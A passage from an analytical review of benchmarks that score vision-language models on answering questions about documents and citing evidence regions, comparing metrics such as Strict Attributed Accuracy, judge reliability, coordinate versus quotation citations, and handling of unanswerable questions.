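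Masking covers only the elements in the package. If the chairman's letter repeats the revenue figure but the search missed that copy, the table still counts as crucial, and a box around the letter adds nothing to box recall. Experts who audited 200 questions rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average. They were told to judge whether the evidence supported the answer, so the audit might not have revealed missing copies.

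### Strict Attributed Accuracy

Each reply gets three scores. A judge model rates the answer from 0 to 5. It also looks at crops of the cited regions and rates from 0 to 5 how well they support the answer, which is the relevance score. The third score is box recall at an IoU of 0.5, counted over the crucial elements only. The reply passes if

answer ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or box recall ≥ 0.6).

Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) is the share of questions on which the reply passes. If there are two elements, a model must find both to pass on recall, because finding one gives a recall of only 0.5. If there are three, finding two is enough.

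In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a contract allows five one-year extensions, and models must give the hourly rates of a technical lead and a programmer for each extension. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 both gave all ten rates correctly and scored 5 for the answer. Gemini boxed the table headed "Contract Optional Years", so it passed with a recall of 1 and a relevance of 5. GPT-5.4 failed, with a recall of 0 and a relevance of 1, because it boxed a different price table, where one first-year rate is $145 instead of $170. A reader who checked that table might well have rejected the correct answer.

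The relevance clause is meant to accept citations that support the answer without matching the crucial elements. For example, on a question about niobium dioxide, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly subtracted 0.14 from 0.40 to get 0.26 electronvolts, but its recall was 0.5. It passed because the judge rated its citations 4.

A weak model's passes can depend almost entirely on the judge. On the 487 questions with evidence in one of several documents, Qwen3-VL-8B had a box recall of 0.0% but an SAA of 6.8%, so practically all its passes came from the relevance clause. The recall clause also has a weakness, because extra boxes never lower recall. A model can pass by boxing the right table along with a dozen irrelevant elements.

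A slightly stricter judge could also fail many citations that this one passes for relevance, because the pass mark is close to the scores that most good answers should get. Under its instructions, the judge should give most good answers a 3 or 4 and choose the lower score when unsure.

The main judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, is also one of the 20 models being evaluated. Ma and colleagues compared its ratings with those of human experts on 200 samples. Qwen gave GPT-5.4's citations an average relevance score of 3.08, and the experts gave them 2.92. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages were 4.12 and 4.03. The differences were not statistically significant. But Qwen and the experts could still disagree about individual citations, and SAA depends on whether each citation's score reaches 4. The comparison also did not include Qwen's own replies.

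Qwen has the highest SAA of any open model at 22.5, ahead of Gemma-4-31B at 20.2. On box recall, which needs no judge, Gemma is slightly ahead, 11.6% to 11.3%. Qwen's first place among open models therefore depends on its own judging. Bias towards its own answers couldn't explain why Qwen is so far behind Gemini, since that bias would narrow the gap.

### How the ranking changes

The table shows eight of the 20 models. The answer score is the judge's average, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Page recall is the share of pages with crucial evidence that the model cited.

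| Model | Answer score | Page recall | Box recall | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 87.9% | 66.0% | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 91.8% | 45.4% | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4% | 31.0% | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 90.3% | 27.4% | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8% | 11.3% | 22.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69.8 | 49.1% | 11.6% | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9% | 7.7% | 17.5 |
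| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1% | 1.0% | 7.5 |

GPT-5.4 has the best answers but ranks third on SAA. Qwen3.6-Plus ranks third on answers, almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but eleventh on SAA. A buyer who compared only answers would see little difference between these three models.

The answer score is an average of ratings, so subtracting SAA from it does not give the share of correct answers with bad citations, but the two scores do put limits on that share. GPT-5.4's answer score of 87.1 corresponds to 4.36 out of 5, so if the judge gave whole numbers, at least 68% of its answers scored 4 or 5. Since 59.0% of its replies passed SAA, between 13% and 41% of its correct answers had failing citations. The same calculation gives 73% to 83% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

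Some of the difference between closed and open models may come from the images they received. The Gemini models read the PDFs directly and GPT-5.4 received full-resolution pages, while most open models received pages shrunk to fit within 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8 and its SAA fell by nearly half, from 22.5 to 11.8. Sharper pages might therefore help the open models, but they would not necessarily close the gap, because Qwen3.6-Plus also received full-resolution pages and its SAA was only 17.5.

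### Wrong places or badly drawn boxes

A low SAA could simply mean that models draw boxes badly. To check this, Ma and colleagues sorted the failed replies into four groups.

| Group | What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The answer scored below 4 | The remainder, about 43–64% |
| Wrong page | Correct answer, but a citation on the wrong page or no box at all | 35–52% together with wrong element |
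| Wrong element | Correct answer and page, but little or no overlap with any crucial element | 35–52% together with wrong page |
| Imprecise box | Correct answer and page, and a box that partly covers a crucial element or lies inside it | 1–5% |

The test for an imprecise box is generous. A box around the revenue row would belong in the last group despite its low IoU, because it lies entirely inside the revenue table. Since that group is so small, Ma and colleagues conclude that models are citing the wrong evidence rather than drawing imprecise boxes around the right evidence.

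The measurements don't support a conclusion this strong, because a model may have found the revenue table but be bad at converting its position into coordinates. If the table is 100 units high and the model places its box 100 units too low, the two don't overlap and the error counts as a wrong element. A reply that correctly describes the location in words but contains no box counts as a wrong page. The breakdown rules out slightly inaccurate edges as the main cause, but it can't distinguish a model that chose the wrong table from one that wrote the wrong coordinates.

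### Quoting the evidence instead

Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, separated these possibilities by changing only how a model cites. They used 719 of CiteVQA's 987 single-document questions, excluding those whose PDF or annotated evidence they could not verify. They gave six open models, from 8 to 31 billion parameters, the same pages and questions twice. In the first run, the models followed CiteVQA's prompt and wrote coordinates, and in the second they copied out the text that supported their answer.

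A separate program finds the region for each quotation. MinerU divides the document into blocks, 388 in a typical file. An embedding model turns each quotation and a picture of each block into lists of numbers, which are similar when the items are related. The program assigns one block to each quotation to maximize the total similarity. It ignores any page number given by the model being scored. That model cites a table by quoting its rows, cells or title, and a figure by quoting its caption.

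The study also defines an attribution hallucination rate, the share of correct answers whose citations fail:

P(SAA = 0 | answer score ≥ 4).

If 80 of 100 answers score at least 4 and 20 of those have adequate citations, SAA is 20% (20 of 100) and the attribution hallucination rate is 75% (60 of 80). In the table, the number before each arrow is for coordinates and the number after it is for quotations. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was not one of the models tested, was the judge.

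| Model | Box recall | Attribution hallucination | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% → 39.9% | 97.0% → 41.2% | 1.4 → 22.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3% → 34.9% | 92.1% → 47.0% | 3.8 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0% → 25.9% | 87.3% → 65.4% | 11.0 → 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1% → 46.9% | 82.1% → 40.5% | 16.1 → 51.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3% → 29.9% | 95.9% → 48.0% | 1.0 → 10.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8% → 44.5% | 87.1% → 38.6% | 9.2 → 42.4 |

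Five models' answer scores changed by at most 2.3 points. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by 6.2 points, mostly on calculations, where the worked example in the coordinate prompt had encouraged it to write out its arithmetic.

The attribution hallucination rate excludes wrong answers, so it is not enough on its own for choosing a model. When the citations are quotations, Gemma-3-12B has a lower rate than Qwen3.5-9B (48.0% against 65.4%), but Qwen gives a correct answer with an adequate citation almost three times as often.

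### What the retriever contributes

The second set-up adds a parser and a retriever, the program that matches text to blocks, so the improvement does not all come from the models. Liu and colleagues ran three controls. In the first, they moved each predicted box to the parser block it overlapped most on the same page, which corrects inaccurate edges. In the other two, they ran the retriever on the question alone, without any quotation, and on the question with the model's answer. Both times, the retriever returned as many blocks as the model had cited. The table gives box recall.

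| Model | Coordinates | Boxes moved to blocks | Question alone | Question and answer | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 9.8% | 27.1% | 38.4% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3% | 5.0% | 27.6% | 37.4% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 32.5% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8% | 22.9% | 25.8% | 40.5% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3% | 6.5% | 29.1% | 41.8% | 29.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8% | 23.5% | 27.3% | 42.8% | 44.5% |

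Correcting the positions of the boxes roughly triples recall for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Inaccurate box edges therefore reduce these models' recall more than the 1–5% in CiteVQA's breakdown might suggest, though that figure counts failed replies rather than missed elements. Even the corrected boxes find less than a quarter of the evidence because many are on the wrong page.

Most of the improvement comes from the retriever, which finds 23% to 29% of the crucial elements from the question alone, several times as many as any model finds with coordinates. The models' quotations add another 13 to 19 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, but only 2.5 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.8 for Gemma-3-12B. For these last two, the jump in recall is little evidence that the model had located the answer.

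Searching with the question plus the model's answer works about as well as searching with its quotations for some models, and better for others. Liu and colleagues treat this as a second way to get location information from the model's own words. But a search for "revenue 2024 $4.8 million" would find the revenue table even if the model had taken the figure from elsewhere in the report or remembered it from training, so this control cannot establish whether the answer depended on the region found.

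The quotations contain useful information that the question and answer lack. Across the six models and a trained version of one of them, recall is 40.8% when searching with the question and answer alone, and 51.9% when taking the better of that result and the quotation search for each question. Combining the question-and-answer search with the question-only search instead adds just 2.4 points, so running a second search does not by itself explain the gain.

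Depending on the model, only 15% to 40% of the quotations appear word for word in a single block. The retriever can match paraphrases, and replacing it with simple word matching lowers recall by 5 to 14 points. But the retriever also returns a region for a quotation that the model made up. Keeping only the 20% of citations with the highest similarity raised precision for Qwen3.5-27B from 30.6% to 43.6%, so a document assistant could usefully withhold the weakest matches.

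CiteVQA's reference boxes also come from MinerU, and this could have favoured citations drawn from MinerU's blocks. But when Liu and colleagues replaced MinerU with Docling, an independent parser, recall fell by only about 3 to 6 points, so shared box boundaries explain little of the improvement.

### Missing ability or unsuitable format

Ma and colleagues take the scores as evidence that small open models lack a fundamental grounding ability. Liu and colleagues argue that the failure is largely an artifact of asking for coordinates, and some of the models' behaviour supports this. Qwen3-VL-30B produced a usable box in only 33.1% of its replies. When Liu and colleagues inspected replies without one, they found that most described the location in words, using page numbers, section titles or table names, which CiteVQA does not count as a citation.

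The prompt may also have contributed to the low coordinate scores, because the axes in its example box are almost certainly swapped. It defines x as the horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but its example box for a table title runs from 584 to 598 in x and from 65 to 371 in y, which would make the title 14 units wide and 306 high. With x and y exchanged, the box becomes an ordinary line of text directly above the example table. Liu and colleagues used the prompt word for word, so their coordinate results share the problem. A model that copied the pattern would put its boxes in the wrong place, although Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently avoided this error. Exchanging the axes in the saved replies and rescoring them would show how much this matters.

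Some models can locate evidence with coordinates. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68.9% box recall with them on CiteVQA's single-document questions, more than any model in the quotation study reached with quotations. Training on labelled regions also helps. The models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that De Grandis and colleagues fine-tuned beat their untrained versions at locating evidence by over 20 points. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe the format as one that models can learn but haven't yet. Someone using one of the untrained models still gets a box in the wrong place.

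A better format does not fix everything, since 39% to 65% of correct answers still have failing citations when models quote their evidence. Liu and colleagues traced 1,034 crucial elements when Qwen3-VL-8B quoted its evidence. The program recovered about 35% of them. Another 16% were among the retriever's top candidates but ranked below another match, and for 14% the parser offered no suitable block. The remaining 35% were not among the top candidates, mainly because the model had not quoted them. A model that leaves out half the evidence for a two-part answer has failed to identify what the reader needs, whatever the format.

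Quotations are also of limited use for figures, because a model can't quote a line on a graph. Qwen3.5-27B found 11.3% of the figure elements when it cited coordinates and 12.7% when it cited quotations, a negligible gain on a sample of only 71.

The two explanations are therefore compatible. Requiring coordinates understates how well some models can locate evidence, particularly the stronger open ones, but all six still omit or misidentify evidence when they can describe it in words. A more direct test would number the parser's blocks on the page and ask the model which one contains the answer, which would require neither coordinates nor a retriever.

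### What training gains and costs

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to quote better evidence, without any labelled regions. The model wrote eight replies to each of 1,584 questions, and training made it more likely to produce replies that scored above the average of their group. A judge model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 5, for the answer (a), the relevance of the retrieved regions (e) and how much of the necessary information they covered (v). The reward was

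(a/5) × (e + v)/10.

A perfect answer with a relevance of 4 and a coverage of 2 scores 0.6. A completely wrong answer scores 0, even if its evidence is perfect.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Box recall | 39.9% | 51.3% |
| SAA | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Attribution hallucination | 41.2% | 28.4% |
| Citations per reply | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Citation precision | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| Box F1 | 32.2% | 28.8% |

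The trained model finds more evidence because it cites more than twice as many regions. When Liu and colleagues cut its citations back to the untrained model's number, its recall fell to about 31%, below the untrained model's 39.9%. Each citation is less reliable than before training, and a reader has to check more regions.

Precision may understate how useful the extra citations are, because it counts any region outside the annotated evidence as wrong. On the 597 questions where the trained model cited more regions than before, the judge's average relevance score rose from 52.3 to 60.1 out of 100. SAA rose from 19.1 to 27.4 when computed without the recall clause, which would let extra boxes inflate the score. This is reasonable evidence that some of the additional regions support the answer, but it comes from one training run and relies on a judge model, although not the one used in training.

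Labelled regions are another option, and people don't have to draw all of them. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to locate evidence with a tool for zooming in on the page, using either 3,000 examples from their automatic pipeline or 5,000 annotated by people. On a set of financial documents, a coarse measure of recall was 82.8% with the automatic examples and 83.0% with the human ones. On new documents from the same collection as the human examples, the model trained on those examples did better, 83.4% to 79.5%.

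### Questions that take several steps

Some questions need a chain of evidence. To find the nationality of a film's director, a reader has to find the director's name on the film's page and then look up that person. In *Chain of Evidence*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a set of 70,418 such questions from Wikipedia screenshots and also used SlideVQA, a collection of questions about presentation slides. The model receives five screenshots, including all those needed to answer the question, and has to list the relevant ones in logical order and box the evidence in each.

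Region scoring is more lenient than CiteVQA's. A box counts if its IoU is at least 0.3 or its centre lies inside the evidence region, provided the model also chose the right screenshot. The first figure in each cell is for Wikipedia and the second for slides. The last two models are versions of Qwen3-VL that the researchers trained on the task, unlike the first two.

| Model | Right answers | Right chain of pages | Right regions |
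|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.2% / 58.5% | 68.1% / 55.4% | 31.7% / 34.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 78.6% / 58.3% | 66.9% / 51.2% | 7.4% / 6.8% |
| Trained 4B model | 78.6% / 52.3% | 89.7% / 77.1% | 71.1% / 51.6% |
| Trained 8B model | 82.3% / 58.8% | 94.4% / 87.5% | 80.4% / 61.0% |

The untrained models again answer far better than they cite. Liu, Cui and colleagues don't report how often a right answer came with the wrong regions, but a minimum can be calculated from their totals. If the region score is the share of questions with a fully correct set of regions, as its definition suggests, at least 61% of GPT-5's right answers on Wikipedia lacked such a set. The comparison with the trained models is uneven because those were trained on 35,210 questions with the same format and style of box. It shows that a small model can learn the task, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 is unable to find the evidence.

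Longer chains made it harder for the 8B model to select and order the pages. Its chain accuracy fell from 96.4% on two-step questions to 88.2% on four-step ones, while its region accuracy stayed at about 80%. These results probably understate the difficulty of long chains in real use, because a question that needs four different pages leaves only one irrelevant page among the five.

The weakest results were on questions that require an inference, such as working out someone's grandfather from two statements about parents. The 8B model chose the right pages 99.5% of the time but boxed the right regions on only 38.4% of the questions and answered 30.5% correctly. Liu, Cui and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to box a conclusion that no page states outright. But a person could box the statements that lead to the conclusion, which are on the page. Inference questions also make up only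 2.3% of the training set, or about 800 examples, so the model may have been trained on too few of them.

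## Benchmarks that score the answer, the NA and the citation together

Ma and colleagues' Strict Attributed Accuracy metric scores answers and citations together, but their benchmark, CiteVQA, has no unanswerable questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues let models abstain in MM-AQA but don't require citations. A benchmark that scores answers, NAs and citations together also has to define a correct citation for an NA. On the example page, no region shows that 2022 revenue is missing.

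### What should accompany an NA

Benchmark builders can handle the citation for an unanswerable question in three ways. They can require an empty citation, so that any box given with an NA is an error. They can ask where the model looked and expect a box around the place where the answer should be. Or they can leave unanswerable questions out of the citation score and grade only the NA.

The table applies each rule to the 2024 and 2022 revenue questions. In each cell, the first mark is for the answer and the second is for the citation. A dash means the rule does not score the citation.

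| Question | Reply | Box around | Empty citation | Where it looked | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "$4.8 million" | Revenue table | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2024 | "$4.8 million" | Employee chart | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2024 | "$4.8 million" | Nothing | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2024 | "$4.1 million" | Revenue table | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2024 | "$4.1 million" | Employee chart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
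| 2024 | "$4.1 million" | Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2024 | NA | Revenue table | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2024 | NA | Employee chart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2024 | NA | Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2022 | NA | Revenue table | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, – |
| 2022 | NA | Employee chart | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, – |
| 2022 | NA | Nothing | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, – |
| 2022 | "$3.4 million" | Revenue table | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, – |
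| 2022 | "$3.4 million" | Employee chart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, – |
| 2022 | "$3.4 million" | Nothing | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, – |

The rules agree on the 2024 question, where the revenue table is the correct citation whatever the model answers. On the 2022 question, a model that invents a figure and draws no box still earns the citation mark under the empty-citation rule, so a benchmark that uses this rule should require both the answer and the citation to be correct instead of adding their marks. Even then, an empty citation adds no information to the NA. A model that answers NA and boxes the revenue table to show that its columns start in 2023 is more helpful, but it fails under this rule.

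To score where a model looked, annotators must mark where it should have looked. This is easy for a missing year but not for a subsidiary that the report never mentions, because a reader would have to search the whole file to confirm that it is missing.

The choice of rule can change a total considerably. In the earlier 100-question example, Model B answered 56 of 80 answerable questions correctly and gave justified NAs to 15 of 20 unanswerable ones. Suppose half of its right answers have correct boxes and none of its NAs has a box. If a reply must earn both the answer mark and the citation mark to pass, B scores 43% under the empty-citation rule and 28% under the rule that an NA must cite where the model looked. If the benchmark leaves out unanswerable questions, B scores 28 out of 80, or 35%. Model C, which always prints NA without a box, scores 20%, 0% and 0% in the same three cases.

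### DocScope's four stages

DocScope (May 2026) comes closest to testing the whole task, but Feng and colleagues don't score the regions a model cites when it answers NA. Its 1,124 questions, 78 of them unanswerable, cover 273 PDFs that average 51 pages.

Claude Opus 4.6 generated the questions from page images. The unanswerable ones had to be about plausible information that was closely related to the document but missing from the pages. The model received only one dense stretch of each document, so the annotators had to make sure the answer wasn't elsewhere in the file. The researchers also removed questions that leading models could answer without the document.

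The benchmark grades each reply in four stages.

| Stage | What counts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Page | The cited pages match the reference pages | Answerable |
| Region | The boxes cover the evidence on correctly found pages | Answerable |
| Fact | The reply states the reference facts just before a citation to the right page | Answerable |
| Answer | The answer means the same as the reference, or is "Unanswerable" where that is correct | All |

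Scoring regions only on correctly found pages avoids counting a page error twice. But a false NA without a citation then lowers page recall and leaves the region score unchanged. A model that answers only when the evidence is easy to find could therefore get a misleadingly high region score.

At the region stage, GPT-5.5 acts as the judge. It sees the page with the reference regions in green and the model's boxes in red, and labels each reference region covered, imprecise or not covered. The strict score counts only covered regions, while the lenient score also counts imprecise ones. If h of g reference regions count as found and the model drew n boxes, then

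recall = h/g and precision = min(h, n)/n,

with the numerators and denominators summed over all pages before dividing. For a page with two evidence regions, a model that draws three boxes and covers one region has a recall of 1/2, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 40%.

The judge's instructions allow a box much larger than the evidence, such as a box around a whole table when the reference is one row. This is more lenient than a strict IoU threshold toward models that cite at a coarser level than the annotators. However, a single box around the whole page would cover both regions and get an F1 of 100%. The prompt even includes an instruction to draw a "conservative bounding box" when the model can't locate the evidence precisely.

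Large boxes can earn credit by accident. When Feng and colleagues gave models only the correct pages, the stronger models' region scores fell. In two published examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the full document and drew large boxes that happened to include the right table row. Given only the correct pages, each drew a small box around the wrong row. The smaller boxes showed more clearly which row the model had chosen, but they scored worse.

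### How well DocScope's judges agree with people

The researchers compared each judge with the majority label of several human annotators. They measured agreement among the annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

| Stage | Judge | Agreement among people | Judge's accuracy | Judge's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 89.5% | 0.82 |
| Fact | Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.61 | 93.1% | 0.83 |
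| Answer | Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.89 | 97.3% | 0.95 |

The answer judge is the most reliable. On the same 150 replies, the older MMLongBench-Doc method was only 80.0% accurate. But Qwen3.6-Plus is both the judge and one of the models being tested, and the comparison doesn't show whether it favours its own answers.

People often disagreed about whether a box covered the evidence, so the standard for the region judge is somewhat uncertain. Feng and colleagues compared how closely GPT-5.5's labels and three overlap measures, including IoU, matched people's ranking of 190 regions. GPT-5.5's rank correlation with people was only 0.05 to 0.08 higher than those of the overlap measures. GPT-5.4's was about 0.1 lower, so using it as the judge would have been worse than measuring overlap.

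The answer key also has some gaps. Four people examined 150 cases in which a model had used a page outside the key. In 2.7% of them, the page contained necessary evidence that the annotators had missed, and in another 10.7% it repeated evidence found elsewhere. These two groups made up 11 of the 50 cases for GPT-5.4, so its reported page precision is probably a little too low.

### Different leaders at different stages

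The table shows nine of the 18 general-purpose models. Region F1 is the strict score.

| Model | Page F1 | Region F1 | Facts | Right on answerable | Justified NA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% | 39.7% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.0% | 42.9% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 44.5% | 72.1% | 70.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 78.9% | 29.6% | 66.4% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
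| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.1% | 28.8% | 61.3% | 65.5% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 57.4% | 59.4% | 64.0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.1% | 27.2% | 58.6% | 48.9% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.9% | 21.6% | 52.0% | 31.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 56.4% | 7.5% | 53.1% | 30.9% | 83.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is best at finding pages and answering, GPT-5.4 at marking regions, Claude Opus 4.7 at stating facts, and Qwen3-VL-235B at recognizing unanswerable questions.

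GPT-5.4 leads on regions partly because regions are scored only on pages the model found correctly. It found 72.4% of the evidence pages, while Sonnet found 90.1%. Multiplying each model's region score by its page recall gives about 42% for GPT-5.4 and 40% for Sonnet. This removes most of the 13-point gap, though the adjustment is rough because F1 also includes precision.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well above GPT-5.4 on CiteVQA's box recall but below it on DocScope's region score. Unlike DocScope, CiteVQA uses an IoU threshold and counts evidence on pages the model missed, and the example box in its prompt may have misled some models. Any of these differences could contribute to the reversal, so neither result alone shows which model locates evidence better.

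The NA column is also hard to interpret alone, because the results don't include false NA rates. Gemma-4-26B recognized 83.7% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 30.9% of the answerable ones correctly, so it may reply "Unanswerable" whenever it fails to find the evidence. Qwen3.5-27B's NA score is more convincing, because it did better than GPT-5.4 on both kinds of question. Feng and colleagues find that model size has little to do with recognizing unanswerable questions and recommend treating that ability as a separate dimension.

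Overall accuracy gives NA very little weight. GPT-5.4 scores 62.7% overall and Qwen3-VL-235B scores 51.4%, but they would tie if 27% of the questions were unanswerable and each model kept its current success rates on answerable and unanswerable questions. A program that always printed "Unanswerable" would score about 6.7% overall, just below Docopilot 2B, a small model designed for documents, which scores 6.9%.

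### The margin of error on NA

These results come from the 730 questions in DocScope's test set. The paper doesn't say how many of them are unanswerable, but the percentages suggest about 49. Gemini's 75.5% would be 37 of 49, GPT-5.4's 44.9% would be 22, and Qwen3-VL-235B's 85.7% would be 42. Of the 23 published percentages, 22 match a whole number of questions out of 49, though one matches only if the researchers rounded down. The exception is VidoRAG's 5.9%. VidoRAG is a search-based system.

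For a success rate p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.755 and n = 49, the margin of error is 0.12, or 12 points, so Gemini's rate on similar questions could plausibly be from about 63% to 88%. The same formula gives a margin of only about 3 points for its answerable questions. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so the true margins could be wider if several questions come from the same document.

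Each unanswerable question is worth about two percentage points. Gemini's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on NA is three questions, which is too few to rank them. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-235B differ by 20 questions, or 41 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing models on all 78 unanswerable questions would reduce Gemini's margin of error only to about 9.5 points.

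### Few correct answers have complete evidence

Feng and colleagues also counted how many correct answers came with a complete evidence chain, meaning that no pages, regions or facts were missing. The table groups each model's correct answers by what was missing.

| Model | Nothing missing | Regions only | Facts only | Regions and facts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 28.4% | 9.6% | 13.9% | 19.0% |
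| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 8.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.4% | 43.2% | 4.6% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 44.0% | 3.4% | 23.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.9% | 38.9% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 28.2% |

GPT-5.4 has the highest score, 29.1%, under a strict standard that requires a complete chain. A reader may not need a complete chain to check an answer. When only the regions are incomplete, the reply still gives the right pages and the right facts. If those replies also counted as adequate, GPT-5.4 would score 57%, Gemini 58% and Sonnet 63%. GPT-5.4 is therefore the best choice for someone who needs exact regions, but not for someone who only needs page numbers.

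Feng and colleagues call the 19.0% of GPT-5.4's correct answers whose citations are missing pages "completely unreliable". That is probably too harsh for some of them, because the group appears to include answers that need evidence from four pages and cite three of them perfectly.

The totals also seem to include justified NAs, although the page, region and fact stages exclude those questions. GPT-5.4 got about 436 answerable questions right and gave 22 justified NAs, for a total of 458. The chain analysis counts 468 correct answers, possibly because the researchers used a slightly different set of questions. Justified NAs have no reference evidence to complete, and few can have counted as complete chains, since Qwen3-VL-8B gave about 36 of them but had only three complete chains. Removing GPT-5.4's 22 justified NAs from its total would raise its share of complete chains to about 30.5%.

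In another experiment, the researchers gave four models progressively more of the reference evidence. Supplying only the right pages raised accuracy by 4.1 points for Sonnet and 11.6 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Adding descriptions of the right regions made little further difference. Adding the reference facts produced the largest gain and raised Sonnet's accuracy to 92.0%. Feng and colleagues conclude that extracting facts is the main bottleneck.

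Their review of nearly 200 errors supports this conclusion, since misreading caused 76.5% of the errors at the fact stage. The experiment is weaker evidence, because if the prompt already states that 2024 revenue was $4.8 million, the model has almost nothing to do. The regions were also described as coordinates in text, which are of little use to a model that handles coordinates badly.

### VISA and credit for an empty box

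Models were already learning to give both NAs and boxes before DocScope. *VISA* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trained versions of Qwen2-VL to return an answer, the number of the page image that contained it, and one box. Each model received three screenshots. In a fifth of the cases, the researchers replaced the screenshot containing the answer, making "No answer" the correct output.

Boxes needed an IoU of 0.5 with the reference. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, first with the answer always present and then with the no-answer cases added.

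| Test | Correct boxes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages | 37.7% → 41.6% | 41.8% → 51.1% |
| Medical papers | 59.9% → 66.8% | 39.2% → 50.3% |

It is odd that the box score rises, because the added cases have no evidence to box. If they make up a fifth of the full test and performance on the other questions stayed the same, the box score on the added medical cases must be

(66.8 − 0.8 × 59.9)/0.2 ≈ 94%.

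The same calculation gives about 95% for answers. These figures fit a rule that gives credit for an empty box when the correct reply is "No answer". On Wikipedia, the implied scores are 57% for boxes and 88% for answers, so either the rule was more complicated or performance on the answerable questions changed. If empty boxes did earn credit, the seven-point rise on medical papers would come from the model recognizing missing answers, not from drawing better boxes.

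### Rewarding a model for showing where it looked

In *Look as You Think*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VISA's data, including no-answer cases made by swapping the source page. Their method, LAT, has the model draw a box around a region for each reasoning step that refers to the document. The model first learned the format from examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and people corrected. Reinforcement learning on 5% of the original training data then favoured replies that received higher rewards than others to the same question.

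| Part of the reward | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Answer | Matching the reference, with partial credit for shared words |
| Reasoning steps | Text that resembles the boxed region, and boxes that don't largely repeat each other |
| Final citation | The right page and an IoU above 0.5 |
| Format | 1 if correct, −1 if not |

A correct "No answer" has no reference box, so by the published formula it can't earn the reward for the final citation. This shouldn't discourage models from answering NA, because no other reply to the same question can earn that reward either. On an answerable question, a right answer with the right box earns both the answer and citation rewards, while a false NA should earn neither.

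The reward for reasoning steps doesn't need a reference region. It applies only when the answer is good enough, and it compares the text of each step with a crop of the region the model boxed. As written, it could reward a model that boxes the revenue table, observes that the columns start in 2023, and then replies "No answer". This is close to grading where the model looked, without anyone having to mark the region in advance. However, similarity between the text and the crop is weak evidence that a step is true, since "this table has no 2022 column" could also closely match a revenue table that has one.

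The table compares LAT with the untrained model and with a VISA model trained on the full dataset. Each cell shows how often the answer was correct, then how often the box was correct.

| Test | Untrained | VISA model | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one page | 69.4% / 0.8% | 74.1% / 28.3% | 73.1% / 57.8% |
| Medical papers, one page | 43.8% / 2.9% | 49.6% / 62.2% | 46.2% / 48.4% |
| Wikipedia, three pages | 52.5% / 1.0% | 58.7% / 31.6% | 64.8% / 41.4% |
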